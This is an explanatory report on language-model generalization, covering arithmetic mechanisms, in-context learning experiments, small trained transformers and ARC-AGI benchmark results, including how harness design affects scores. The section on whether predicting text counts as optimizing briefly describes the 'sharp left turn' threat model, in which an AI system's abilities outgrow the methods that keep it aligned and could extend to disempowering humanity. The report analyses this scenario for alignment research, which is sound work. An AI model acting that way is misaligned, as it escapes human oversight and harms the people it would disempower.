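Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment in base 8, leaving out each digit in turn. The models again had the most difficulty with the digits at the ends of the range, now zero and seven. The researchers compared the models' internal representations of the digits to check whether the models were interpolating between neighbouring digits. Digits in the middle of the range had more neighbours with similar representations than digits at the ends, which fits that explanation. If the models were interpolating, they relied more on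 similarity to familiar numbers than on a rule about how numbers combine.

### More clauses in a word problem

Zhao and colleagues also tested ten open models on longer word problems. They made 50 templates from questions in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, and could add between one and six clauses to each. One question describes 6 boxes of 8 orange crayons, 7 boxes of 5 blue crayons and one box of 11 red crayons, and asks for the total, which is 94. An extra clause adds 4 boxes of 6 green crayons, which raises the total to 118. The longer question requires one more multiplication and one more addition, but no more advanced mathematics.

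All ten models became less accurate as the number of clauses increased, including those with extra training in mathematics or reasoning. Some mistakes were in the addition itself. One model gave 32 as the sum of 4, 3, 2, 1, 5, 3, 4 and 6, when the correct answer is 28. Other mistakes came from losing track of the terms. One model listed nine numbers correctly but then added one of them, 48, twice. Another left 100 kilograms of guavas out of a total weight of fruit and also added the remaining numbers incorrectly, getting 4,000 instead of 3,800.

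Zhao and colleagues think this resembles mistakes their small transformers made when sorting numbers, such as combining the first digits of one number with the last digits of another, but they acknowledge that the resemblance does not prove the causes are the same. Some of the decline would also be expected from a model using a perfectly general method. If it handled each term correctly 98% of the time, it would get 94% of three-term problems right and 83% of nine-term problems. The decline would show that a model lacked such a method only if accuracy fell faster than its error rate on single terms predicts. Some of the added clauses also depended on earlier ones, as in "Riley has 10 fewer stuffed animals than Tenly", which made those problems harder for reasons besides length.

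### How a model gets from 36 + 59 to 95

Wrong answers are only indirect evidence of a model's method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku produced its answers. Zhao and colleagues summarize its findings on addition as two complementary mechanisms, one that represents the rough size of the answer and another that works out its last digit.

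The sum 36 + 59 shows how this could give an exact answer without carrying. Rounding 59 to 60 gives a rough total of 96. Rounding to the nearest ten changes a number by at most 5, so the true answer lies between 91 and 101. Separately, 6 + 9 = 15, so the answer must end in 5. The only number between 91 and 101 that ends in 5 is 95.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a generalized helix, a curve like a coiled spring. A number's position around the coil can represent where it falls in a repeating cycle, such as the cycle of last digits, and its position along the coil's length can represent how large it is.

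They propose that the models add by means of a "Clock" algorithm, which combines the helices for a and b to produce the helix for a + b. A clock face with ten hours shows the idea. Each hour takes up 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324 degrees. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn and another 180 degrees, and 180 degrees is the position of 5. A network can add angles by multiplying and adding their sines and cosines, since

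cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

On this clock, a carry is a complete turn. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked their account by intervening on the models' internal activity. They found that the helix has a strong causal role in addition and subtraction, and some causal role in multiplication and integer division.

### Hundreds of small patterns

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a less tidy conclusion. They studied two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had extra training in arithmetic. Their main example, Llama 3 8B, represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it produces an answer such as 158 in one step.

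To find which parts of the network matter, the researchers ran the model on a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's output with its output on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They counted a component as important if the probability of the right answer fell sharply or the probability of the other problem's answer rose. They then replaced the outputs of all the other components with average values. The important components alone accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

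A few of the model's components copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the input. Neurons in the second half of the network's layers then raise the probability of particular answers. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, are enough for accurate results. One of them responds to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the probability of every number in that range. Suppose another neuron responds to answers that end in 8. For 226 − 68, the two together would favour 158, 168 and 178, and other neurons would have to distinguish 158 from the rest. The correct answer becomes the most probable because it fits more of the patterns these neurons respond to than any other number does.

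The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to a recognizable pattern of this kind. They call the result a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized answers. The patterns already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic early in training, so they do not seem to be left over from an older method that the model later replaced with a better one.

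The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 could be responding to a position on a ten-hour clock, and one that responds to answers between 150 and 180 could be responding to a position along the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark also use the helix to model the activity of individual neurons. The two accounts still differ on whether these parts form a single method. Nikankin and colleagues had already considered an earlier account of addition based on repeating waves and judged it only part of a more complex mechanism. They analysed only problems that the models answered correctly, so this part of their work does not explain the models' errors.

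### Learning the largest digit first

The way small models learn to add also differs from the school method. When Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to add four numbers, the models learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. Their errors shrank from hundreds to tens to single units. The order was the same when the models wrote their answers backwards, when the researchers made the network ten times larger, and when they fine-tuned a version of Pythia already trained on ordinary text.

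The researchers attribute this to which patterns are easy to detect in the training data. If one of the four numbers starts with 9, the total is likely to be larger, so that single digit helps to predict the thousands. But a number ending in 7 gives no information by itself about the last digit of the total, because the other three numbers are random. The lower digits become informative only in combination with the carry, which the model has to represent first.

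To test the explanation, they replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The models then failed to learn the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. A pupil working from right to left could still have learned them, because the units never depend on the thousands. Written working cut training from about 60,000 steps to 10,000 or 1,000, depending on the format, but the models still did not learn the digits in the right-to-left order taught in school.

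A rule learned in an unusual order can still be correct. The models that Zhao and colleagues selected for their tests of difficult carries had all scored above 97% on ordinary sums. But the order helps explain why success at one length might not extend to another, since these models learned something closer to refining an estimate than to repeating one step for each column.

### Does a collection of heuristics count as generalization?

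A collection of heuristics counts as generalization if generalization means solving new problems from a familiar range. Llama 3 8B can answer an addition problem in a single token when the total is at most 1,000, and there are about 500,000 such sums. Nikankin and colleagues explain most of its performance with 3,200 neurons for each operation, or about one for every 157 sums. A table that stored each sum separately would need about 500,000 entries. The same neuron can contribute to thousands of sums, including many that never appeared in the training text.

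A model also doesn't have to use the method taught in school, as long as its method gives the right answer across the range for which someone claims it works. People who are good at mental arithmetic estimate, round and check the last digit, and we still say they can add.

A carrying rule needs the same 200 facts about columns however long the numbers are, but a method that combines an estimate of the sum with its exact last digit needs a more precise estimate as the numbers get longer. For a sum near 100, the estimate can be off by about 5%. For a sum near 100,000, it has to be within 0.005%, unless the model has other mechanisms for the digits in between. Neurons that respond to fixed ranges of answers have the same limitation, since a neuron that responds to totals from 150 to 180 doesn't help with a total of 40,000. A model that uses these methods can get every short sum right and still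 fail on longer ones, so its accuracy on short sums doesn't show whether it will fail.

In Chollet's terms, this is still local generalization, though the mechanisms behind it are much more compact than the training data. The experiments with longer numbers, base 9 and a missing zero all changed the kind of sum, and the models usually had trouble with the new kinds.

### Written steps and calculators

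The findings about heuristics concern answers that a model gives in one step. A model that writes out its working can solve a long sum as a series of short ones, so its heuristics only have to be reliable for single columns. This could make a narrow method much more general, provided the model also keeps track of where it is in the sum. In the coin-flip experiment, written steps let a model handle sequences well beyond the length of its examples, although small errors continued to accumulate.

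Long multiplication gives a model more chances to make a mistake than addition does. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit products, plus carrying and a final addition. To get the whole answer right half the time, a model would need to be about 99.8% accurate on each product, even if it made no mistakes in the carrying or addition. Reasoning models such as o1 are better suited to long multiplication than models that answer immediately.

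Many current systems can also pass a calculation to a calculator or run a short program. A correct 40-digit product then shows that the model recognized a multiplication, copied the numbers accurately and reported the result. The tool applies the general rule, so the score is no evidence that the model has learned it. A test of the model's own arithmetic has to switch such tools off and report accuracy separately for each number length. The coin flips and the extended word problems did not involve long multiplication, so neither experiment indicates how close a reasoning model without tools comes to the accuracy it would need.

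## Is doing an untrained task the same as generalizing to a new domain?

An untrained task is one that nobody optimized the model for, such as addition for GPT-3 or translation for PaLM. The training text may still contain many examples of it. A new domain is a field of tasks for which the training text contains neither examples nor the method. A model can therefore do an untrained task without generalizing to a new domain, so the table lists the two separately.

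| | The training text contains the task or its method | The training text contains neither |
|---|---|---|
| Developers optimized the model for the task | Translation, by a system built to translate | An invented game, after the developers have trained the model to play it |
| Nobody optimized the model for the task | Arithmetic by GPT-3, translation by PaLM | An invented game, explained for the first time in a prompt; perhaps word scrambling |

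PaLM's translations belong in the lower left cell, because Briakou and colleagues found translations in its training text. Arithmetic belongs there too, since the web contains both sums and explanations of how to carry digits. Word scrambling is harder to place. Brown and colleagues thought such an artificial task was unlikely to appear in the training text, which would put it on the right. However, puzzle pages include anagrams with their solutions, so anagrams may belong further left than words with stray symbols inserted.

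In the invented game, two players take turns adding a letter to a row. No vowel may follow another vowel, and whoever writes the third S loses. The web probably doesn't contain this game, but it does contain vowels, turn-taking and advice on planning ahead. Even a new domain shares something with the training text, so the line between the two columns isn't sharp.

If the developers had trained a model on thousands of rounds of the game, good play would show only that the training had worked. Broad generalization in Chollet's sense requires success on a wide range of tasks in the lower right cell, so success at one invented game would not be enough.

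### Does predicting text count as optimizing?

In 2022, alignment researchers at DeepMind proposed a definition that seems to describe that cell. Under it, a system generalizes if it performs well in new domains "not optimized for during training", without being tuned for them. The researchers were analysing the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI system's abilities extend to many new domains while the methods for keeping it aligned with human intentions stop working. They needed such a definition because no developer would directly train a system to disempower humanity, so that ability would have to come from training for other things.

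GPT-3's arithmetic passes this test if "optimized" refers to what the developers set out to improve, but fails if it refers to whatever the training procedure rewards. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, which includes the tokens of every sum in the text, even though nobody chose those sums as a goal.

Both meanings are useful. A developer worried about surprises should care about every ability that nobody planned, including those the model picked up from examples on the web. But predicting how a model will handle tasks missing from its training text requires the stricter meaning, and GPT-3's arithmetic is weak evidence of that kind of generalization. The definition also requires the domain to be new, and arithmetic isn't new to a model trained on the web, even if next-token prediction doesn't count as optimizing for it.

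In the online discussion of the definition, one reader suggested that humans already prove this kind of generalization is possible. Another replied that this depends on what counts as a new domain and as performing well. People who learned to crawl on hardwood floors can crawl on carpet, but people who learned to hunt fly larvae would need more training to hunt big game. Models and people can both satisfy the definition easily if carpet counts as a new domain, but if a new domain has to be as different as big game is from larvae, people also fail without more training.

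A fair comparison between people and models would therefore give both of them tasks equally far from what they already know, with similar help. A person who sees a few demonstrations before trying something new is in roughly the same position as a model with a few-shot prompt, though it is unclear whether the demonstrations teach the model the task or only indicate which task to do.

### Wrong answers in the prompt

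Brown and colleagues intended terms such as "few-shot" to leave open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognizes a pattern from its training. Their experiments did not distinguish between the two.

Putting wrong answers in a prompt's examples is one way to test whether a model learns the task from them or only recognizes it. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative" at random. These labels should mislead a model that learns the task from the pairs, but a model that only needs to recognize that the task is rating reviews should do about as well as it would with correct labels.

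In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran this test on six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, including GPT-3. They used each model both to predict the label from the text and to predict the text from the label, and counted each use as a separate model, for a total of 12. The 26 datasets were all classification or multiple-choice tasks, and each prompt normally contained 16 examples. The researchers tested GPT-3 on only six datasets because of its cost.

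Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered nearly all the models' scores by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even examples whose labels were all wrong led to better scores than no examples. With such examples, GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement on multiple-choice tasks, though it lost nearly 10 points on classification.

Other parts of the prompt mattered more. When the researchers replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, scores mostly fell by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to format them.

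Min and colleagues conclude that their models did not pick up the connection between inputs and answers from the examples in the prompt, but did adapt to the format and the range of answers. The models therefore learned new tasks from the prompt only if learning includes such adaptation. They add that in-context learning may not work at all when a model has not already captured the connection between inputs and answers in pretraining. If so, prompting would be limited to the left-hand column of the table.

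Some results differ greatly from the averages. On one set of financial texts, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Min and colleagues also cite later work by Kim and colleagues (2022), in which reversing the labels substantially lowered classification scores. They note that artificial tasks may depend more on correct examples. Arithmetic could be one of those tasks, but they did not test it.

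### Labels with no meaning

Random labels show how well a model does when it can only recognize a task. To measure task learning as well, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, also tested prompts with no instructions and with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols in place of "positive" and "negative". The model could not recognize the intended labels, so it had to work out from the examples that, say, 1 meant positive and 0 meant negative. The researchers randomly reassigned the labels for each prompt because they had found that models already associated 0 with negative.

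They define pure task recognition with an equation. If a prompt contains inputs x₁ to xₖ with labels y₁ to yₖ, a model that only recognizes the task satisfies

p(y | x, the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ)) = p(y | x, the inputs xᵢ, the labels yᵢ)

where x is the new input and y its label. In other words, shuffling the labels among the examples would not change the model's answer. Task learning uses the information in the pairing, which the right-hand side leaves out.

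Pan and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models got larger or prompts got longer. Even the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 was about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With meaningless labels, small models did poorly however many examples they had, but accuracy rose steeply with size. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 needed only 16 examples to do as well with meaningless labels as with ordinary ones.

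This qualifies the earlier result, which came mostly from models with at most 13 billion parameters. Random labels hurt performance more in larger models, so those models were making more use of the pairing between inputs and labels. Because Pan and colleagues tested the full GPT-3, their finding applies to it directly, at least for classification.

GPT-3's learning in these tests was modest, however. A model that works out that 1 means positive has learned a new name for a category, but it still relies on its existing ability to tell a favourable review from a hostile one. On the harder task of judging whether one statement follows from another, accuracy with meaningless labels rose more slowly as models grew. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might solve even these prompts by matching them to concepts from pretraining, which would make task learning an advanced form of task recognition.

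Razeghi and colleagues ran a similar test for arithmetic, replacing "plus" with "#" in addition problems. GPT-J did far worse on these than on ordinary addition problems, so most of its success on the ordinary ones depended on recognizing a familiar operation.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was correlated with worse in-context learning. By combining models adaptively, they got two small models to outperform a single model more than twice as large. A low score on a new task may therefore come partly from a model falling back on a familiar task instead of following the examples.

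### Choosing between known families of functions

To be sure that a task is new to a model, researchers have trained small models on tasks they chose themselves.

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers with 9.5 million parameters on numbers instead of text. Each training sequence listed inputs to a mathematical function with their outputs, and the model had to predict the output for the next input. The function changed between sequences, so the model had to infer the task from the examples, as in few-shot prompting.

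In one experiment, half the training sequences came from linear functions that used all 20 input values, and half from linear functions that used only two. The resulting model did about as well on each family as a model trained on that family alone. It had learned to identify the family and predict accordingly, which is close to task recognition. A model trained on only one family did badly on the other, although all the functions were linear.

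The researchers then trained a model on straight lines and cosine waves. Given points from a line or a wave, it continued the pattern. But it could not fit points from a weighted sum of the two. Its predictions were reasonable when one dominated the sum and erratic when both contributed substantially.

They also varied how quickly the waves repeated. The average training frequency was 1, and frequencies below 0.01 or above 5 had a probability of less than one in ten million, so at most about 100 of the billion training sequences contained them. The model still worked on somewhat rare frequencies but failed on the extreme ones.

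Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on any general ability built into transformers. This supports the coverage argument more directly than the evidence from GPT-3 does, because the researchers knew exactly what the training data contained. But the model was trained on only two families of functions, and choosing between them was always enough, so training did little to reward learning a method for combining them.

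### When unseen tasks became solvable

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained small transformers on a much larger number of related tasks. Each task was a formula of the form

z = ax + by mod 29

where "mod 29" means the remainder after division by 29. There are 29 possible values for a and 29 for b, which makes 841 tasks. If a is 3 and b is 5, for example, then x = 4 and y = 6 give 42, and the remainder is 13. The model never received a or b. It saw up to 32 examples of x, y and z and had to predict z for new values of x and y.

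The researchers trained models on some of the 841 tasks and tested them on others. With few training tasks, a model could at best memorize the tasks and work out which one a prompt used. It could then handle new values of x and y, but it failed on pairs of a and b missing from its training. With at least 256 training tasks, about 30% of the total, models could solve tasks they had never seen. They also became less accurate on their training tasks, which suggests they had changed their method.

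The internal evidence fits this. With only a few examples, the models looked for an example they could multiply to get the question. If the prompt gives 21 as the answer for (2, 3), doubling both numbers gives (4, 6), and doubling the answer gives 42, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 29. With about ten examples, a four-layer model could also combine several of them. If the same task gives 13 for (1, 2) and 0 for (3, 4), adding the pairs gives (4, 6) and adding their answers gives 13. Both methods work for every a and b, so the model doesn't need to have been trained on the task.

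This is a stronger form of task learning than attaching new labels to familiar categories, because the model could get the formula for the answers only from the prompt. But all 841 tasks belong to one family and use the same 29 numbers, so the unseen tasks were still in a familiar domain. A formula that multiplied x by y would have been a better test of a new domain.

He and colleagues also had to arrange the training carefully, giving every task equal space in each batch of examples and selecting the training tasks in groups of four. When they sampled the batches at random instead, the models could not learn any of the tasks. Web text has no such arrangement, so we cannot apply the threshold of 256 tasks to language models. A six-layer model trained on 256 tasks learned to solve unseen ones but lost the ability as training continued.

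### How much does variety help?

Voigt and colleagues trained models to recover formulas from numerical data. They compared three ways of choosing a million training formulas: for variety in structure, in behaviour (the shape of the curve a formula produces), or in both. The table gives the percentage of new formulas that each model recovered at the first attempt.

| Variety in the training formulas | Test with variety in both | Test with variety in behaviour | Test with variety in structure |
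|---|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| Behaviour only | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Both | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |

The improvement from about 10% to about 19% is relative to the model trained for variety in behaviour. The gain was smaller relative to the model trained for variety in structure, which scored 13% to 16% outside its own distribution. But the behaviour-only model did much better than the mixed model on the kind of test the behaviour-only model was trained for.

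The kind of novelty also mattered. When the test formulas had unfamiliar structures, the score fell from 18.8% to 13.0%, the drop of about 30% described earlier. When the formulas produced unfamiliar curves, it stayed at 13.1%. The models could apparently use familiar structures to produce unfamiliar curves, but had more trouble finding a structure unlike those they were trained on.

Outside their training distributions, the models mostly solved problems that were close to a training formula. Voigt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were blending remembered examples instead of composing solutions from basic principles. The pattern may also arise because distant formulas are harder to recover.

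### From particular tokens to a rule

A model can also solve every problem in its training distribution without learning the rule behind them. Li and Webb (2026) studied this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, using two patterns, ABA and ABB. A prompt might give "cat dog dog" as an example, then "sun hat" for the model to complete. The example follows ABB, so the answer is "hat". With "cat dog cat" as the example, the answer would be "sun". The actual prompts used arbitrary tokens instead of words.

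The researchers trained transformers of about 90 million parameters from scratch and tested whether the models represented the pattern internally in a way that did not depend on the particular tokens. They computed the average difference in a model's internal activity between the two patterns, then added it while the model processed a prompt. They counted a flip if the model then gave the answer that the other pattern required. A high flip rate meant that the model was using an abstract representation of the rule.

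More varied training data produced higher flip rates:

- With 200 different training examples, the flip rate was close to zero. From 100,000 examples it was 100%.
- With a vocabulary of 100 tokens it was 5%, and from 500 tokens it was close to 100%.
- With 100 tokens and ten patterns instead of two, it rose from 5% to 95%.

In another experiment, some tokens appeared only as A during training and others only as B. When this applied to every token, a model could learn each token's role and ignore the pattern. The models still scored near 100% on ordinary tests, but the flip rate fell to nearly zero. Li and Webb then tested models with the roles reversed, so that every token was in a role it had never had in training. Models trained on 100 tokens failed, while models with a larger vocabulary succeeded.

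This may help explain why Zeng and colleagues' models could not add zero, which never had that role in their training. Arithmetic has only ten digits, so those models resembled Li and Webb's models with small vocabularies. The comparison is loose, because a model must learn more than a digit's role to add it.

Li and Webb also got high flip rates from a simpler network without attention, the component that lets transformers relate tokens to one another. They conclude that varied data matter more than the network's design. Some models with small vocabularies developed the abstract representation only long after they had learned to solve the task.

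### What small models can show about large ones

GPT-3 has more than 18,000 times as many parameters as Yadlowsky and colleagues' model, and about 1,900 times as many as Li and Webb's. Success in a small model is good evidence that next-token training can produce a general method, like the one He and colleagues found, which worked on tasks missing from the training data. A small model's failure is weaker evidence about large models, because in Pan and colleagues' tests task learning appeared only as models grew.

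Larger models do not always generalize better, though. In He and colleagues' experiment with 256 training tasks, a four-layer model kept more of its ability to solve unseen tasks than a six-layer model, which had enough capacity to memorize the training tasks and eventually did. In Voigt and colleagues' experiments, larger models did better overall, but the gap between their performance on familiar and unfamiliar structures was wider. If capacity and the variety of the data both matter, parameter count alone is not enough to predict a larger model's result from a small model's.

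The experiments also depend on clear boundaries between families of tasks, and Yadlowsky and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to define such a family in ordinary text, or what a mixture or combination of families would be. They tried to bring their experiment closer to language by turning the numbers into tokens, but the model barely improved in training. Li and Webb's models reproduced only part of the mechanism that other researchers had found in large language models. Li and Webb say it is unclear how their results carry over to models trained for much longer on mixed data. Voigt and colleagues did not test models that write out intermediate steps, as many current systems do.

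The web contains far more kinds of task than any of these training sets. If variety leads models to learn general rules, web-trained models may have learned rules that the small models did not. But that variety also makes it more likely that the training text already covers any task chosen to test them. To tell whether a large model has learned a general rule or has seen the task in training, researchers need tasks that the web is very unlikely to contain.

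## How do models do on tasks made to be absent from their training text?

Researchers have at least three ways to find tasks that the web is unlikely to cover. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, invents puzzles and does not publish the ones it uses for scoring. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests whether models can write programs in languages that hardly anyone uses. Researchers can also use unsolved math problems, since no text should contain their solutions.

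Each approach removes some of the help a model could get from its training text and leaves the rest.

| Test | What the text should lack | What the text may still contain |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI puzzles and games | The scoring puzzles and their rules | Other puzzles and games, including published examples of the same format |
| Obscure programming languages | More than a small number of programs in the language | The same algorithms, written in Python or explained in words |
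| Open mathematical problems | A solution | Methods, related results and failed attempts |

A model may fail a task because it is unfamiliar or because it is hard. A comparison can help to separate these causes. ARC Prize gives its puzzles to members of the public, and Sharma and Chopra also set their problems in Python, a language familiar to models. Open mathematical problems have no such comparison, because people have failed to solve them too.

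### Puzzles made of coloured squares

Chollet's original ARC puzzles, which ARC Prize now calls ARC-AGI-1, consist of pairs of grids filled with coloured squares. In a simple puzzle, each example input might show three blue shapes on a black background, and each output would show the same grid with the largest shape turned red. The solver sees a few such pairs and has to produce the output for a new input without being told the rule. The next puzzle has a different rule, such as extending a line until it hits a wall. Facts from the web are of little use because the puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects, size and number.

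Until December 2024, language models scored low on ARC while doing well on other benchmarks. That month, an early version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored over 75% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

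ARC-AGI-2 kept the static format but made the puzzles harder. In ARC Prize's public contest on ARC-AGI-2, the best entry in 2025 solved 24% of the private puzzles. A year later, four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results ARC Prize released on 4 December. Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the earlier contest, describes "refinement loops" as that year's defining theme. In one version, a system writes a small program that should turn each input grid into its output, runs it on the example pairs, and uses the mistakes to revise it before answering. This is a flexible way to solve an unfamiliar puzzle, but it depends on having examples with known answers.

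The technical report also describes competitive results from networks with only 7 million parameters and no pretraining. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 contest. Both are smaller than the smallest GPT-3 model. A system can therefore solve many of the puzzles without learning from web text. It doesn't need broad abilities either, since networks with no pretraining on text can't translate or answer trivia questions.

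### Games without instructions

In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that players receive no instructions or stated goal, so they have to try actions, watch what changes, work out what counts as winning and plan how to get there. These games are further from ordinary prompting than an invented game whose rules a user explains, because the model has to discover the rules as well as follow them.

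A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it needed compared with a person:

score = (human actions ÷ model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the person needed 10 actions, the model would score 25% for the level if it needed 20, and 1% if it needed 100. Only actions that change the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. Later levels carry more weight because they require a better understanding of the game.

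The human figure in this formula was demanding. In March it was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. People had solved every game, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. OpenAI estimates from the official game records that the average tester scored about 48%, which is the score for finishing every level with 1.44 times the reference number of actions.

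The first models to take the test scored almost nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.37%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, according to The Decoder. The table shows how quickly later models improved under ARC Prize's standard conditions.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
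| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The scores for the last two models come from Faisal's report. GPT-6 Astra's score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also describes how the model played. Astra turned each game into a compact set of symbols. In one game, it wrote down a planned sequence of changes to the lengths of coloured mechanisms. In another, it wrote down the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's more precise and informative.

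### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same games, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model each new state of the game, carries out the model's moves and determines what the model can see of its earlier work.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry notes forward, but it has to decide what to write in them. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning from move to move and shortens long conversations by replacing older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

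| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. In the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, possibly because a model that does little private reasoning puts more of its thinking into the notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

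OpenAI had noticed the importance of memory two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines the failures of GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output shrank to about a sixth of its previous length.

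OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also suggest that a large part of the shortfall under standard conditions came from how the test handled memory, not from an inability to understand the games. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that removes it makes the model work under unfamiliar conditions as well as play an unfamiliar game.

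The Standard harness measures whether a model can master a new game through an interface that is the same for everyone, which includes taking good notes, while the adapter measures whether it can master the game with the memory system its maker provides. The adapter's score is informative about how models handle unfamiliar tasks as long as the adapter contains no knowledge of the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet makes the same distinction. He accepts general settings that are open to all users and that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3, but not harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

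In an early test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness hand-designed for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who built the harness had done much of the generalizing themselves, and their work did not transfer to the unfamiliar game.

Comparing scores from different conditions can make progress look larger or smaller than it was. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra had the adapter and Sol did not. Comparing Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% is also flawed, because OpenAI measured the 38.3% on the public games, where Sol had scored 13.3% even in the official harness, compared with 7.8% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. Under the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

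The newest results have the same gap. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one. He also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% with an adapter.

ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even in games the models solved. It now finds that once the best models understand how a game works, they usually need about as few actions as a person.

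### Can developers train for the format?

ARC Prize scores models on secret games, but the games' general format and 25 examples have been public since March 2026. A developer could make hundreds of similar games and train a model on them by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exploring, inferring rules and planning. Each secret game would still be new to the model, but the model would have been trained to play unexplained grid games. Success would then look more like local generalization, in Chollet's sense, than it did when the format was new.

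It is hard to tell whether Opus 5 scored high because it was trained on similar games. ARC Prize attributes the score to stronger logical reasoning, which lets the model explore and plan more independently. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public and has not explained the improvement. Training on similar games is a plausible cause, but there is no evidence that Anthropic used the test's own games.

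Witness, a separate benchmark of private interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, provides some evidence. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about the same as Anthropic's own Fable 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, Opus 5 was well ahead of the Fable models, which scored around 20%. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was also far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

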